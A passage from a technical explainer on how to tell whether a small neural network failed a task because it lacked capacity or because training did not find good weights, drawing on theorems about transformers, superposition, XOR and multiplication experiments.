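# How to tell capacity limits from optimization failure when a small model does not learn a task

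## What a failed training run can and cannot show

A toy model is a small neural network that researchers train on a simple artificial task to study its workings in full. Most toy models come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count small networks that add integers or do modular arithmetic as part of the field's history. They say AI safety motivates much of the work, because researchers hope that knowing a model's mechanisms will help them detect and control dangerous behaviour.

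Sometimes a toy model never learns its task, or learns it without developing the mechanism researchers hoped to study. The easiest explanation is that the model is too small. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), for instance, describes five-layer language models trained on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple children's stories. Their neurons respond to syntax, characters' states and narrative conventions, but not to abstract reasoning or world knowledge. The paper attributes this gap to "the model's limited capacity". Capacity may be the cause, but the training data could also explain the gap. Children's stories contain little abstract reasoning or world knowledge, so a much larger model trained on them might lack the same features.

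*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) starts from a training run whose accuracy oscillates and never becomes respectable. The network may be too big and have overfitted its data, its size may be fine but the training procedure cannot find the best weights, or there may be no weights that compute the function. A researcher cannot tell from the accuracy curve alone which of these has happened.

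### The parts of a small network

A network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit, or neuron, in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A common choice is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of units in a layer. When layers differ in width, *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the width of the largest hidden layer. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, width also covers attention heads, which let each position in a sequence use information from other positions.

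Training begins from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones, and at each step the procedure, gradient descent, works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a little way downhill:

new weight = old weight − η × slope of the loss

The factor η is the learning rate. If it is too large, training can overshoot a good solution, and if it is too small, the training budget can run out before the network makes much progress. The seed is the number that determines a run's random starting weights and the order of its data. Two runs that differ only in their seed start with different weights and may reach different solutions.

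Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that researchers add to the loss to discourage overfitting, can determine whether a run succeeds. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on images with randomly assigned labels. The network fitted 99.82% of the labels without weight decay, but a network of the same size failed to converge with it.

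Many toy models are built to study superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a network representing more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions, by giving the features directions that overlap slightly. In computation in superposition, a layer also computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, by sharing neurons among them. Both let a network of a given width represent or compute more, so when they fail to appear, it is natural to suspect that the network is too narrow.

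### Splitting the shortfall

Fix an architecture, a task and a target loss T, the level at which researchers would call the task solved. Let L*(w) be the lowest loss that any weights whatever can reach in a network of width w. (Strictly it is a limit, because some losses approach their minimum only as the weights grow without bound.) Let L(A) be the loss that an actual training run A reaches. Then

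L(A) − T = [L*(w) − T] + [L(A) − L*(w)]

The first bracket is the capacity part. If it is positive, no weights at this width meet the target, so the network has a capacity limit. The second bracket is the optimization part, which cannot be negative because no run can beat the best possible weights. If the first bracket is negative and the run still misses the target, the failure is an optimization failure, because weights that meet the target exist and training did not reach them.

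Suppose the target loss is 0.01 and a run stalls at 0.20. If L*(w) is 0.15, capacity accounts for 0.14 of the 0.19 shortfall and optimization for the other 0.05. If L*(w) is zero, the network could have met the target, and optimization accounts for the whole shortfall. The researcher sees a loss of 0.20 in both cases.

The distinction between capacity limits and optimization failure adapts an older one from *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, in which Bottou and Bousquet divided a learned predictor's error into three parts. The approximation part depends on how close the chosen family of functions can come to the best predictor, the estimation part comes from having only a finite sample, and the optimization part comes from stopping the minimization early. A researcher who generates artificial data can often produce as much as the model needs, which shrinks the estimation part and leaves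 the other two. Bottou and Bousquet also concluded that the optimization part can be made insignificant on small problems, where computing time is no constraint, but this does not carry over to neural networks. Their analysis of gradient methods assumed a loss with a single minimum, which a neural network's loss generally isn't guaranteed to have. A run can settle in a poor spot and stay there however much computing time is available.

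Weight decay makes the split between capacity and optimization slightly less clear. Training then minimizes the loss plus a penalty on large weights, so even perfect minimization can leave the loss above L*(w). The excess counts toward the optimization part, because L*(w) is the minimum loss over all weights, including large ones.

For every task, L*(w) cannot rise as the network gets wider. Jiao and colleagues note that a narrow network can be embedded in a wider one by filling the extra entries with zeros, so the wide network can do whatever the narrow one can. A similar argument applies to depth. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) compared plain networks of 20 and 56 layers on a standard set of small images and found that the deeper one had the higher training error. Yet one can build a 56-layer network that matches the 20-layer one by copying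 the 20 trained layers and setting the rest to pass their input through unchanged. The deeper network's best weights would therefore have given a training error at least as low as the 20-layer network's, but training had not found them. He and colleagues then added shortcut connections, which carry a layer's input past it without adding parameters. On the larger ImageNet collection, where a plain 34-layer network had done worse than an 18-layer one, the shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error from 28.54% to 25.03%.

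### When the loss is low and something is still missing

The two brackets describe runs whose loss stays too high, but some negative results come from runs whose loss is as low as it needs to be.

In an objective mismatch, the expected mechanism is possible at the given width, but a different solution has a lower training loss. For example, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, with heavier penalties for errors on the more important features. When the features were dense, meaning nearly all of them were active at once, the network represented only the two most important. When the features were sparse, the same kind of network represented more than two, in superposition.

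The sparse runs show that two dimensions can hold more than two features, which is not apparent from the dense run alone. Features that share dimensions interfere with one another. On dense data, this interference raises the loss more than representing extra features lowers it. On sparse data, two features are rarely active at once, and the ReLU with a negative bias can filter out much of the remaining noise. Even an ideal optimizer would not have produced superposition in the dense network, so its absence is not a reason to widen the network or change the training recipe. The results of compressed computation, a toy model, are also open to misreading. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* reports that the model's apparent gains vanish without an unintended mixing term in its training labels.

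In a data failure, the network fits its training data by a rule that does not solve the task in general. In an extreme case, Zhang and colleagues trained the Inception image classifier on randomly labelled images. The labels followed no rule, so the network memorized them. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.78% on test images, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10%.

Toy tasks have a rule, but networks can still fail to learn it. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers on strings of brackets with a limit on nesting depth. The transformers learned the task when the test strings were as long as the training strings, but performance fell when they were trained on lengths of 8 to 32 and tested on lengths up to 256. Training loss alone would not reveal this failure. More data does not always fix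 a "data failure", since Altabaa and colleagues found that the way a transformer encodes position strongly affects whether it can handle longer inputs.

### Why one success outweighs many failures

L*(w) is the lowest loss that any set of weights can reach. A training run yields one set of weights, so a run that stalls at 0.20 shows only that L*(w) is at most 0.20. Showing a capacity limit requires a lower bound on L*(w) that is above the target loss. A hundred failed runs don't provide one, because they establish only that L*(w) is no higher than the lowest loss among them. A single set of weights that meets the target is enough to rule out a capacity limit.

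Failed runs make a capacity limit more likely to the extent that the same training recipe reliably finds solutions where they are known to exist. That reliability has to be measured separately.

Weights that solve the task show that the model has enough capacity, however they were found. They may come from a lucky seed, be worked out by hand, or, with some further argument, come from a "winning ticket", a sparse subnetwork of a larger network that trains to full accuracy from its original starting weights. Altabaa and colleagues graded their models on this basis. They trained one transformer design, four layers deep and 256 units wide, with five seeds per setting, and counted a task as solved at a given input length if at least one seed passed the accuracy threshold at some size of training set. This is the right rule for judging capacity, but it would be far too generous for judging how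 dependable training is.

Setting weights by hand can show, without any training, that a model has the capacity for a task. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) uses an artificial language in which each sequence is one randomly drawn symbol repeated to the end. The paper proves that suitable weights bring a transformer's loss arbitrarily close to zero for any vocabulary size, even with internal vectors of only two dimensions. The researchers then trained a model with 106 million parameters and vectors of 576 dimensions, and learning still became harder as they raised the vocabulary from 1,024 symbols to 131,072. Given the proof, limited capacity cannot explain that difficulty.

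Establishing a capacity limit takes an argument that covers every possible setting of the weights, and for transformers such arguments are hard to come by. Kozachinskiy and colleagues supply one for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones. They measure a function's average sensitivity: the number of single-bit flips that would change its answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity every flip changes the answer, so the figure is n. They prove that for any function a one-layer transformer computes, the figure grows no faster than the square root of n times a power of log n. On long enough strings that falls short of n, so no one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths. (A particular short length may still be within reach.)

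An explicit construction shows that a four-layer transformer can compute parity. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on the same task and could not get them to fit even the training data, which they take as a sign of an optimization barrier. The comparison is not exact, because the trained networks encoded position differently from the constructed one. Still, several theories had predicted that transformers would fail at parity because they cannot express it, and these four-layer networks failed apparently because they were hard to optimize.

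*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports on two graph tasks in which a model must find its way from a root. On the harder task, even a 12-layer model could not reliably learn the correct first step. The paper attributes this to optimization, since choosing that step is a parity-like problem. On the easier task, the 12-layer model was near perfect, while a two-layer model kept returning to the root, about ten times on average, which the paper attributes to capacity. The 12-layer model's success shows that 12 layers suffice for the easier task, but not that two layers are too few. Whether some two-layer weights would also work depends on L* for the two-layer network, and the evidence about that is a set of failed training runs. Limited capacity is a plausible explanation, but these results don't establish it.

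### Two neurons for any number of names

*Computation in Superposition* illustrates the problem with a network that must recognize eight famous athletes from a first name and a last name. It should answer "famous" for Babe Ruth and Peyton Manning and "not famous" for Peyton Ruth.

The researchers began by designing a six-neuron solution that uses computation in superposition, meaning that it handles more facts than it has neurons. Each neuron has a list of four athletes and fires only when both the first name and the last name belong to someone on its list. Each athlete appears on exactly three lists. The network adds up the neurons that fire and subtracts 2.5. Peyton Manning sets off three neurons and scores 0.5, which counts as famous. Peyton Ruth sets off only the two neurons whose lists include both Manning and Ruth, and scores −0.5. Babe Jordan sets off none. The lists amount to a three-digit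 binary code for each athlete, so the number of neurons grows slowly as athletes are added. For 64 athletes, the design needs 12 neurons.

Rick and Kyle then trained a six-neuron network to see whether training would produce the same design. It only partly did. A couple of neurons raised the output for famous pairs, as planned, but others worked in pairs to lower the output for false combinations, a method neither researcher had thought of.

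The method needs only two neurons. Each first name gets its own score, and the matching last name gets the opposite score: Babe +1 and Ruth −1, Peyton +2 and Manning −2, and so on. If s is the sum of the two scores in the input, one neuron computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s), so their outputs add up to the absolute value of s. This total is 0 for a matching pair and at least 1 for a mismatched pair such as Peyton Ruth (2 − 1 = 1), so any total above 0 means "not famous".

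Whether a given width is sufficient depends on exactly how the task is defined. Two neurons can recognize any number of first and last name pairs, not just eight, as long as the scores stay distinct and no name belongs to more than one pair. Suppose Michael Jordan, Michael Johnson and Magic Johnson are all on the list. Because the scores in each pair must cancel, both first names get the same score and both last names get its opposite, so the network will also recognize Magic Jordan, who is not on the list.

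A network with one ReLU neuron cannot represent this task, but a network with two can. A single neuron's output only rises, or only falls, as the summed score s increases, so the network can only set a cut-off and call everything on one side of it famous. For any two true pairs and the two false pairs made by swapping their last names, both true sums would have to lie on one side of the cut-off and both false sums on the other. This is impossible because the same four scores go into each set of sums, so the two true sums have the same total as the two false ones. Barez and colleagues trace the study of what particular architectures can and cannot represent back to Minsky and Papert in 1969.

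For training at width two, Rick and Kyle used LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero. The cancelling trick still works with it. When they started the scores at negative values, training reliably recovered the two-neuron solution. Without that start, training needed help to escape local minima, which are sets of weights that no small step improves. Lowering the learning rate aggressively helped, as did the noise from training on small batches of examples.

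Once training had found the solution, it could recover it after a disturbance. Random noise of about 10% of each weight's size was enough to reduce accuracy, but further training restored a perfect score. The difficulty was finding the solution in the first place. A researcher who trained two neurons from an ordinary start, saw the run stall, and knew only the six-neuron design could reasonably have concluded that two neurons were too few. That researcher would have estimated three times as many neurons as necessary for eight athletes, and six times as many for 64.

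## The case that the model was too small

A model can be too small for a task. Its weights can store only a fixed number of bits, and each layer can move only a limited amount of information from one position to another. If the task needs more than that, changing the seed or learning rate or training for longer won't help. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis on large language models, argues that the architecture alone sets a ceiling on the accuracy of long chains of reasoning, and that past a critical depth "no amount of training moves it". Guo puts that depth at between 19 and 31 across twelve architectures, and reports that fine-tuning on solutions of the ideal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy.

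Failed fine-tuning cannot establish a limit on what a model can do, so the claim rests on Guo's proof. That proof concerns long reasoning in large models, not whether a small network can fit a small task. Proving limits on toy models requires separate theorems, and several exist.

### Counting what the weights can hold

The simplest capacity bounds come from counting functions. A network whose weights take up B bits has at most 2^B possible settings, so it can compute at most 2^B different functions. Suppose the task is to memorize a table of ten entries, each with one of four labels. There are 4^10 = 2^20 such tables, so an architecture that can learn every one of them needs at least 20 bits of weights, which rules out a network with a single 16-bit weight.

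Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a general lower bound on the length of a network's weights. If one architecture must be able to compute every function in a family F, then almost all of those functions need weights at least log₂|F| bits long. To prove this, they imagine a sender who encodes a message as a function from the family and transmits only the weights that compute it. The receiver runs the network on every input to identify the function, then decodes the message. If the weights were usually shorter than the message, this scheme would compress arbitrary messages, which is impossible.

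The argument does not depend on activation functions, connections or training, so a better optimizer cannot get around it. But it applies to the family of functions as a whole and, as Adler and Shavit point out, sets no minimum size for any particular function. A toy model usually has to learn only one function.

### Bits per parameter

A 16-bit weight can hold at most 16 bits, but trained networks store much less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on generated biographies of imaginary people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, which together carry about 47.6 bits. The paper used each model's loss on the facts themselves to calculate how many bits it had stored.

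When training showed each fact 1,000 times, the models reached about 2 bits per parameter at their peak, across sizes from 1 million to half a billion parameters and regardless of depth or width. None exceeded 2.3. When training showed each fact only 100 times, the peak fell to about 1 bit. It fell much further when seven of every eight training tokens were junk: at 100 exposures, storage of the useful facts dropped by a factor of 20. The size of the network hadn't changed in any of these comparisons. (Allen-Zhu and Li had to use random facts, because a designer who knew the facts in advance could build them into the architecture and need no weights at all.)

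In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers of one to eight layers on random token sequences instead of text, because a model can only memorize such sequences. As the dataset grew, the amount each model memorized rose and then levelled off. The plateau averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added less than 10%. Morris and colleagues note that gradient descent may miss the best weights, so their figures are a lower bound on capacity.

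*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarizes the capacity estimates from this line of work as 2 to 4 bits per parameter. That range doesn't hold for every toy model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) repeated the random-data measurement on two-layer transformers with one attention head and obtained only 0.785 bits per parameter.

Song and Ye's main task makes a good worked example. Their networks learn division modulo a prime p, a form of arithmetic in which numbers wrap around to zero when they reach p. For p = 113 there are 113 × 112 = 12,656 problems, and training uses half of them, or 6,328. Suppose that the answers followed no rule and each could be any of the 115 tokens in the vocabulary. Each answer would then carry log₂ 115 ≈ 6.85 bits, and the whole table about 43,300 bits. Dividing by a storage rate gives a minimum size:

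| Bits per parameter | Where the rate comes from | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.785 | Song and Ye, two-layer toy transformers | 55,000 |
| 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 22,000 |
| 3.51 | Morris and colleagues, 16-bit weights | 12,300 |
| 16 | Every bit of a 16-bit weight | 2,700 |

Only the rate in the bottom row comes from a proof. The other three come from training runs, so they reflect optimization as well as capacity. They still help in planning an experiment, since they indicate roughly how large a model must be before ordinary training is likely to work.

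Real division follows a rule, which lowers the requirement again. Song and Ye found that the first models to reach near-perfect accuracy on both training and held-out problems had slightly fewer than the 55,000 parameters that their own rate implies. Those models had learned something more compact than the table. A bits-per-parameter estimate suits toy tasks that are pure memorization, but it can easily be too high for tasks with a rule.

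### The price of computing in superposition

Adler and Shavit used counting to study how many neurons a network needs to compute many features at once, a question closer to interpretability. In their main case, the network receives m inputs, each on or off, with only a few on at a time. It must produce m′ outputs, each the AND of two inputs (on only if both are on).

The outputs come in a fixed order, so a single set of ANDs yields m′! different functions, one for each ordering. Since log m′! is roughly m′ log m′, the weights need at least on the order of m′ log m′ bits to distinguish these functions. Adler and Shavit assume that every layer has n inputs and n outputs, and therefore n² weights. With a constant number of layers and a constant number of bits per weight, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′). The bound keeps this form even if the network is wrong on a fixed share of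 inputs below half. They also construct a network that needs only on the order of √m′ · log m′ neurons, so the bound is close to the best possible.

This result strongly supports the capacity view. A network can represent m′ features with as few as log m′ neurons if it doesn't have to compute anything from them. A researcher who sized a network by how many features it could represent might therefore make it far too small to compute with them, and no amount of training would fix that.

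The neuron bound assumes that inputs and outputs are themselves in superposition, squeezed into n numbers, but many toy models give every input and output its own slot. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni studied a version like that, and Adler and Shavit acknowledge that its construction uses fewer neurons than their bound would permit. This is possible because a layer that connects m separate inputs to n neurons has n × m weights, and the outputs add n × m′ more, so there is far more room for the same information. Repeating the count for that layout gives a minimum of only about log m′ neurons. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trains a toy model on ANDs of pairs of inputs, says its model does not approach Adler and Shavit's limits because it restricts neurons but allows many parameters.

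The proven minimum drops from the order of m′ log m′ bits to the order of m′ bits if the network may give its answers in any order and make some errors.

### Why one layer struggles with induction

Counting ignores how a network is wired. Another kind of proof identifies a bottleneck in the wiring and shows that too much information would have to pass through it. The best-known example concerns the induction-head task, which interpretability researchers often use because trained language models commonly learn to do it. Given a sequence, the network must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) gives the example baebcabebdea, where the last letter is a and the previous a was followed by b, so the answer is b.

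Two layers can do this with one head each. In the mechanism that *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes, the first-layer head attends to the previous token, so each position also carries information about the token before it. The second-layer head can then attend to a position whose previous token matches the current token, and copy the token at that position.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that one layer needs vastly more. Let h be the number of heads, m the width of the vectors, p the number of bits of precision and n the length of the sequence. A one-layer transformer that solves the task must have

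h × m × p ≥ c × n

for some constant c. With two layers, h and m can stay constant while p grows only as log n.

The proof starts with a game in which Alice holds k bits and Bob holds a number between 1 and k. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at the position given by his number. Because Alice doesn't know which bit he needs, her message must determine all k bits, so it must be at least k bits long.

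Now turn the game into an induction problem. Put one of Bob's symbols before each of Alice's bits: a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others. Then add a final question mark. If Alice holds 1, 0, 1, 1 and Bob wants the third bit, the sequence is

0 1 0 0 ? 1 0 1 ?

The correct prediction at the end is whatever followed the earlier question mark, which is Alice's third bit. A transformer that solves the induction task therefore also solves Bob's problem.

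The remaining step is to show that Alice and Bob could run a one-layer transformer between them using a short message. At the final position, an attention head computes a weighted average,

output = (sum of wⱼvⱼ) / (sum of wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the attention that token j receives and vⱼ is the vector that it contributes. In a single layer, both depend only on token j, its position and the final question mark. They do not depend on token j's neighbours. Alice can thus total up the contribution of her own bits without knowing where Bob put his question mark. For each head she sends the average of her vectors, which is m numbers, and the logarithm of her total attention, which is one more. Bob adds in his own tokens and finishes the calculation. The message takes about C × h × m × p bits for some constant C, and it must be at least k = (n − 1)/2 bits long. That gives the bound.

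This no longer works with a second layer, because by then each of Alice's tokens has mixed with the symbol in front of it, which only Bob knows.

The theorem allows any function after the attention layer, so even an enormous feed-forward network (the ordinary layers of neurons that follow attention) would not make the model capable of the task. The theorem's other assumptions are more restrictive.

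A proof that a transformer is too small for a task has to limit either its precision or its output network. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, explains that with unlimited precision, an attention layer can pack the whole input into the digits of a number, and a large enough output network can then compute anything from it. Kozachinskiy's one-layer bounds therefore allow unlimited precision but restrict the output network.

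The theorem also applies only to networks that answer every possible input exactly, so it sets no minimum size for a network that gets 99% of sequences right. The hard sequences have the alternating form shown above, which may never appear in a toy dataset. But Sanford and colleagues mention an average-case bound that Peng and colleagues proved for a related task, so the worst-case assumption isn't always necessary.

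### From a growth rate to an actual width

Sanford and colleagues' theorem can't explain why a one-layer transformer with one head, a width of 64 and 16-bit precision fails to learn induction, unless the sequences are longer than about 8,300 tokens. In the proof, Alice rounds each number to 3p bits after the binary point, where p is the precision in bits, and the numbers can be large enough to need about p bits before it. With 16-bit precision, that makes roughly 64 bits for each of 65 numbers, or 4,160 bits. The proof produces a contradiction only when Alice holds more bits than that, which requires sequences above the 8,300-token threshold. By comparison, the bracket strings in Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson's experiments had lengths up to 256.

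The same gap appears in a real experiment. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained transformers of width 1,024 on random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The one-layer model struggled to learn induction, while the two-layer model learned it perfectly. One layer may well have been too few, but the theorem doesn't establish this, even though the result fits it. At 16-bit precision, the calculation above rules out a one-layer model of that width only for sequences longer than about 130,000 tokens. That figure falls to around 10,000 with the larger vocabulary, which lets each of Alice's positions hold about 13 bits instead of one. The training data also contained no sequences like those in the proof, since a repeated token was always followed by the same token as before.

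Adler and Shavit's bound is just as hard to convert into a width. For 1,000 ordered ANDs, log₂(1000!) is about 8,530 bits. One square layer of 16-bit weights could hold that with 24 neurons. If each weight stored only 2 bits, the layer would need 66. With two layers, the width would be 17 at 16 bits per weight and 47 at 2 bits. The constant in an asymptotic bound depends on all of these choices, and for a small toy model it largely determines the width.

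Some bounds have no such constant. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that in a one-layer transformer with attention only, k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, whatever the width or precision. The case of one head and two bits is short enough to give here. The head's output is a fraction with a positive denominator, so only the sign of the numerator F matters. F is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one of the two bits, and therefore

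F(0,0) + F(1,1) = F(0,1) + F(1,0)

Parity requires both terms on the left to be zero or more and both terms on the right to be negative, which is impossible. The same cancellation ruled out a single ReLU neuron for the athletes' names. With more heads, Rajaraman and colleagues multiply out the denominators. Each term of the result is still independent of at least one of the k + 1 bits, so the terms cancel as before.

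If a one-layer, attention-only model with three heads fails at four-bit parity, it fails because it is too small, and no further training runs are needed. The theorem no longer applies if the same model has a feed-forward layer. One head can average the bits, which gives the number of ones, and a layer of about k ReLU neurons can compute the parity of k bits from that count.

### How small changes escape a bound

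Xu and colleagues let each head in their one-layer model blend a token's key (which other tokens match against) and value (which they copy) with those of the previous token, adding four learnable numbers per head. They prove that one layer with one head can then perform induction exactly. In training, the modified model learned the task faster than the ordinary two-layer model. An earlier experiment in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) blended only the keys, using one extra number per head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, the ability to improve predictions using earlier parts of the same text, which they had not done before.

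Both changes break the proof at the same step. Once a token's key includes the token before it, Alice can't add up her own tokens' contribution without knowing Bob's symbols. Four extra numbers achieve what a much wider layer might not, so the original limit wasn't one of size in the everyday sense.

Rearranging the data can have a similar effect. *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup* (2025) studies the task of looking up one of N entries. If each key sits at the same position as its value, a single head of constant width is enough, with precision that grows only as log N. If the value comes one position after the key, the size of a one-layer model has to grow as N log N. Two researchers could therefore both test a "lookup task" and reach opposite conclusions about whether one layer is enough.

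Nearly all of these theorems concern a single layer. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) notes that very little is proven about deeper transformers, and that impossibility proofs for two layers on key functions seem far beyond the techniques then in use. Most toy transformers that researchers train for interpretability have at least two layers. When one of them fails to learn a task, anyone who blames its size will usually have no theorem to cite and will have to argue from how other networks behaved in training.

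## The case that training failed

A network can have enough capacity for a task and still fail to learn it from most starting points. Researchers have proved this for some small networks. Other networks failed under ordinary training, then succeeded at the same size when researchers changed the training method.

### XOR with the fewest possible neurons

In *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018), Brutzkus and Globerson proved a result about XOR, one of the simplest tasks that a single neuron cannot do. The input is a pair of numbers, each +1 or −1. The output should be positive if the two numbers match and negative if they differ. The network has k neurons that raise the output and k that lower it:

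output = ReLU(w₁·x) + … + ReLU(wₖ·x) − ReLU(u₁·x) − … − ReLU(uₖ·x)

Here w·x means multiplying each of the two inputs by the neuron's weight for that input and adding the results. Training adjusts only these weights. The smallest k that works is 2. One raising neuron, with weights (1, 1), detects the input (1, 1), and the other, with weights (−1, −1), detects (−1, −1). The two lowering neurons detect the two mismatched inputs in the same way.

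With k = 2, gradient descent from small random weights ends in a wrong solution with probability at least 0.75. The starting weights cause this failure. For any raising neuron, w·x at (−1, −1) is the exact negative of w·x at (1, 1), so the neuron starts out active on only one of the two matching inputs. If both raising neurons start out active on (1, 1), then (−1, −1) has no effect on their weights, because a ReLU neuron receives no gradient from an input on which it is inactive. Training on (1, 1) moves their weights further from (−1, −1), and the mismatched inputs move them only at right angles to that direction. The output for (−1, −1) therefore never rises above zero.

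Two raising neurons start on the same side half the time, and so do two lowering neurons, so the starting weights cover all four inputs in only one run out of four. With k neurons of each kind, the chance of covering all four is (1 − 2^(1−k))², which is 56% for k = 3 and over 99% for k = 10. Brutzkus and Globerson prove that above k = 16, gradient descent finds a correct solution with probability above 99%. In their experiments, a network with k = 50 succeeded and one with k = 2 got stuck.

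A researcher who tried k = 2 with three seeds would see three failures at least 42% of the time, and might well conclude that the network was too small. The exact figures depend on the set-up, in which Brutzkus and Globerson fixed the output weights at +1 and −1. Ordinary training also adjusts those weights, which gives a neuron more ways to escape.

The same cause can also produce what looks like a data failure. In a longer version of the task, the network must detect a matching pair anywhere in a string of pairs. Small networks could fit the training data perfectly with detectors for only some of the patterns, but they then made mistakes on new strings.

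### Four-digit multiplication

The XOR network needed extra neurons to learn reliably. For multiplication, researchers kept the network the same size and changed only the training.

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch to multiply two four-digit numbers and give the answer directly. With standard training, a model with two layers and four heads got less than 1% of the products right, although about 81% of its individual digits were correct. It stopped improving after 13 passes through its 80,800 training examples, even though training continued to 60. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. From these runs alone, even 12 layers might seem too few.

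Bai and colleagues then trained the two-layer model with implicit chain of thought. At first, each training example included the working between the question and the answer. For 12 × 34, the working would be 48, then 360, then the running total of 408. After every pass through the data, the researchers removed eight more tokens of working, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, the model got 100% of the test problems right.

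By then the successful model was receiving the same kind of input as the failed model and answering without writing out intermediate steps, so its weights prove that two layers and four heads are enough for the task. The failed model also reached only about 1% accuracy on its own training examples, which rules out a data failure and leaves optimization as the cause.

The failure was concentrated in the middle digits. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ and b₀ are the units. Column k of the long multiplication adds up every product aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k, plus the carry:

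column total k = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

The last digit of each column's total goes into the answer, and the rest carries over to the next column. For 12 × 34, column 0 is 2 × 4 = 8. Column 1 is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. Column 2 is 1 × 3 plus the carried 1, which makes 4, so the answer is 408.

With four-digit factors, the units digit depends on a single product. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten products, four in its own column and six that feed into its carry. With standard training, the model quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between. They were the only remaining source of gradient, yet their loss stayed flat.

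To see why standard training failed, Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and measured the effect on each output digit. In the failed model, the middle output digits did not respond properly to the earlier digits they depend on. In the successful model, first-layer heads picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at various positions, and second-layer heads collected the products needed for each output digit. Standard training had settled in a local optimum without this arrangement.

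The researchers tested this diagnosis by giving the two-layer model a second target in place of the worked steps. They attached small linear readouts to two of its second-layer heads and trained them to predict the column total, which Bai and colleagues describe as a running sum, at each answer digit:

total loss = loss on the answer + λ × squared error of the readouts

The model reached 99% accuracy when trained with an auxiliary loss, which added a second target weighted by a constant λ. The readouts for this target do not feed into the answer, so they gave the model no extra capacity to produce it.

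These experiments used one learning rate and a fairly small training set. They show that two layers are enough and that one standard training recipe does not find the solution, which is a narrower result than the paper's title suggests.

### Multiplication on a grid

Wei's *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, a reply from March 2026, disputes that multiplication requires a network to combine distant digits. In long multiplication, each step involves only neighbouring digits. Wei argues that the long-range dependencies appear because researchers write the digits in a row and expect an answer in a fixed number of layers.

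Wei instead wrote two binary numbers as a grid, with aᵢ × bⱼ in row i and column j. A neural cellular automaton, a small network that repeatedly updates every cell from its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, moved the values diagonally into one column and passed the carries along it. The network had 321 parameters and was trained on numbers of two to six bits. It got every test problem right, including those with 4,096-bit numbers.

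This shows that the presentation of a problem matters a lot, but too much changed at once to explain why Bai and colleagues' transformer failed. The grid already contains all the products, so the network only has to add them up. The numbers are binary, which keeps the carrying simple. Training supplied the correct next state for each intermediate state. The automaton also takes about n + 2 steps on n-bit numbers, while Bai and colleagues' transformer has to produce each digit in one pass through its layers. The grid was not enough by itself, since a 6,625-parameter transformer trained on it predicted single steps perfectly but failed on longer numbers when it had to apply them repeatedly.

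The two explanations are compatible. When the digits are in a row, the middle of the answer depends on distant digits, and the model did not learn to combine them through standard training. Wei agrees that transformers have the capacity to multiply numbers of a fixed length.

Wei's results across seeds resemble the XOR theorem. With 81 parameters, three of ten seeds learned a rule that worked on longer numbers. With 161 parameters, nine did, and with 321, all ten did. The three successes show that 81 parameters are enough, so the extra parameters helped by making training succeed more reliably.

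### A repetition task that training cannot master

The evidence of sufficient capacity for multiplication was a successfully trained network. *Lost in Backpropagation* instead relies on a proof for SpamLang, its language of repeated symbols. The proof does not explain why larger vocabularies were harder to learn.

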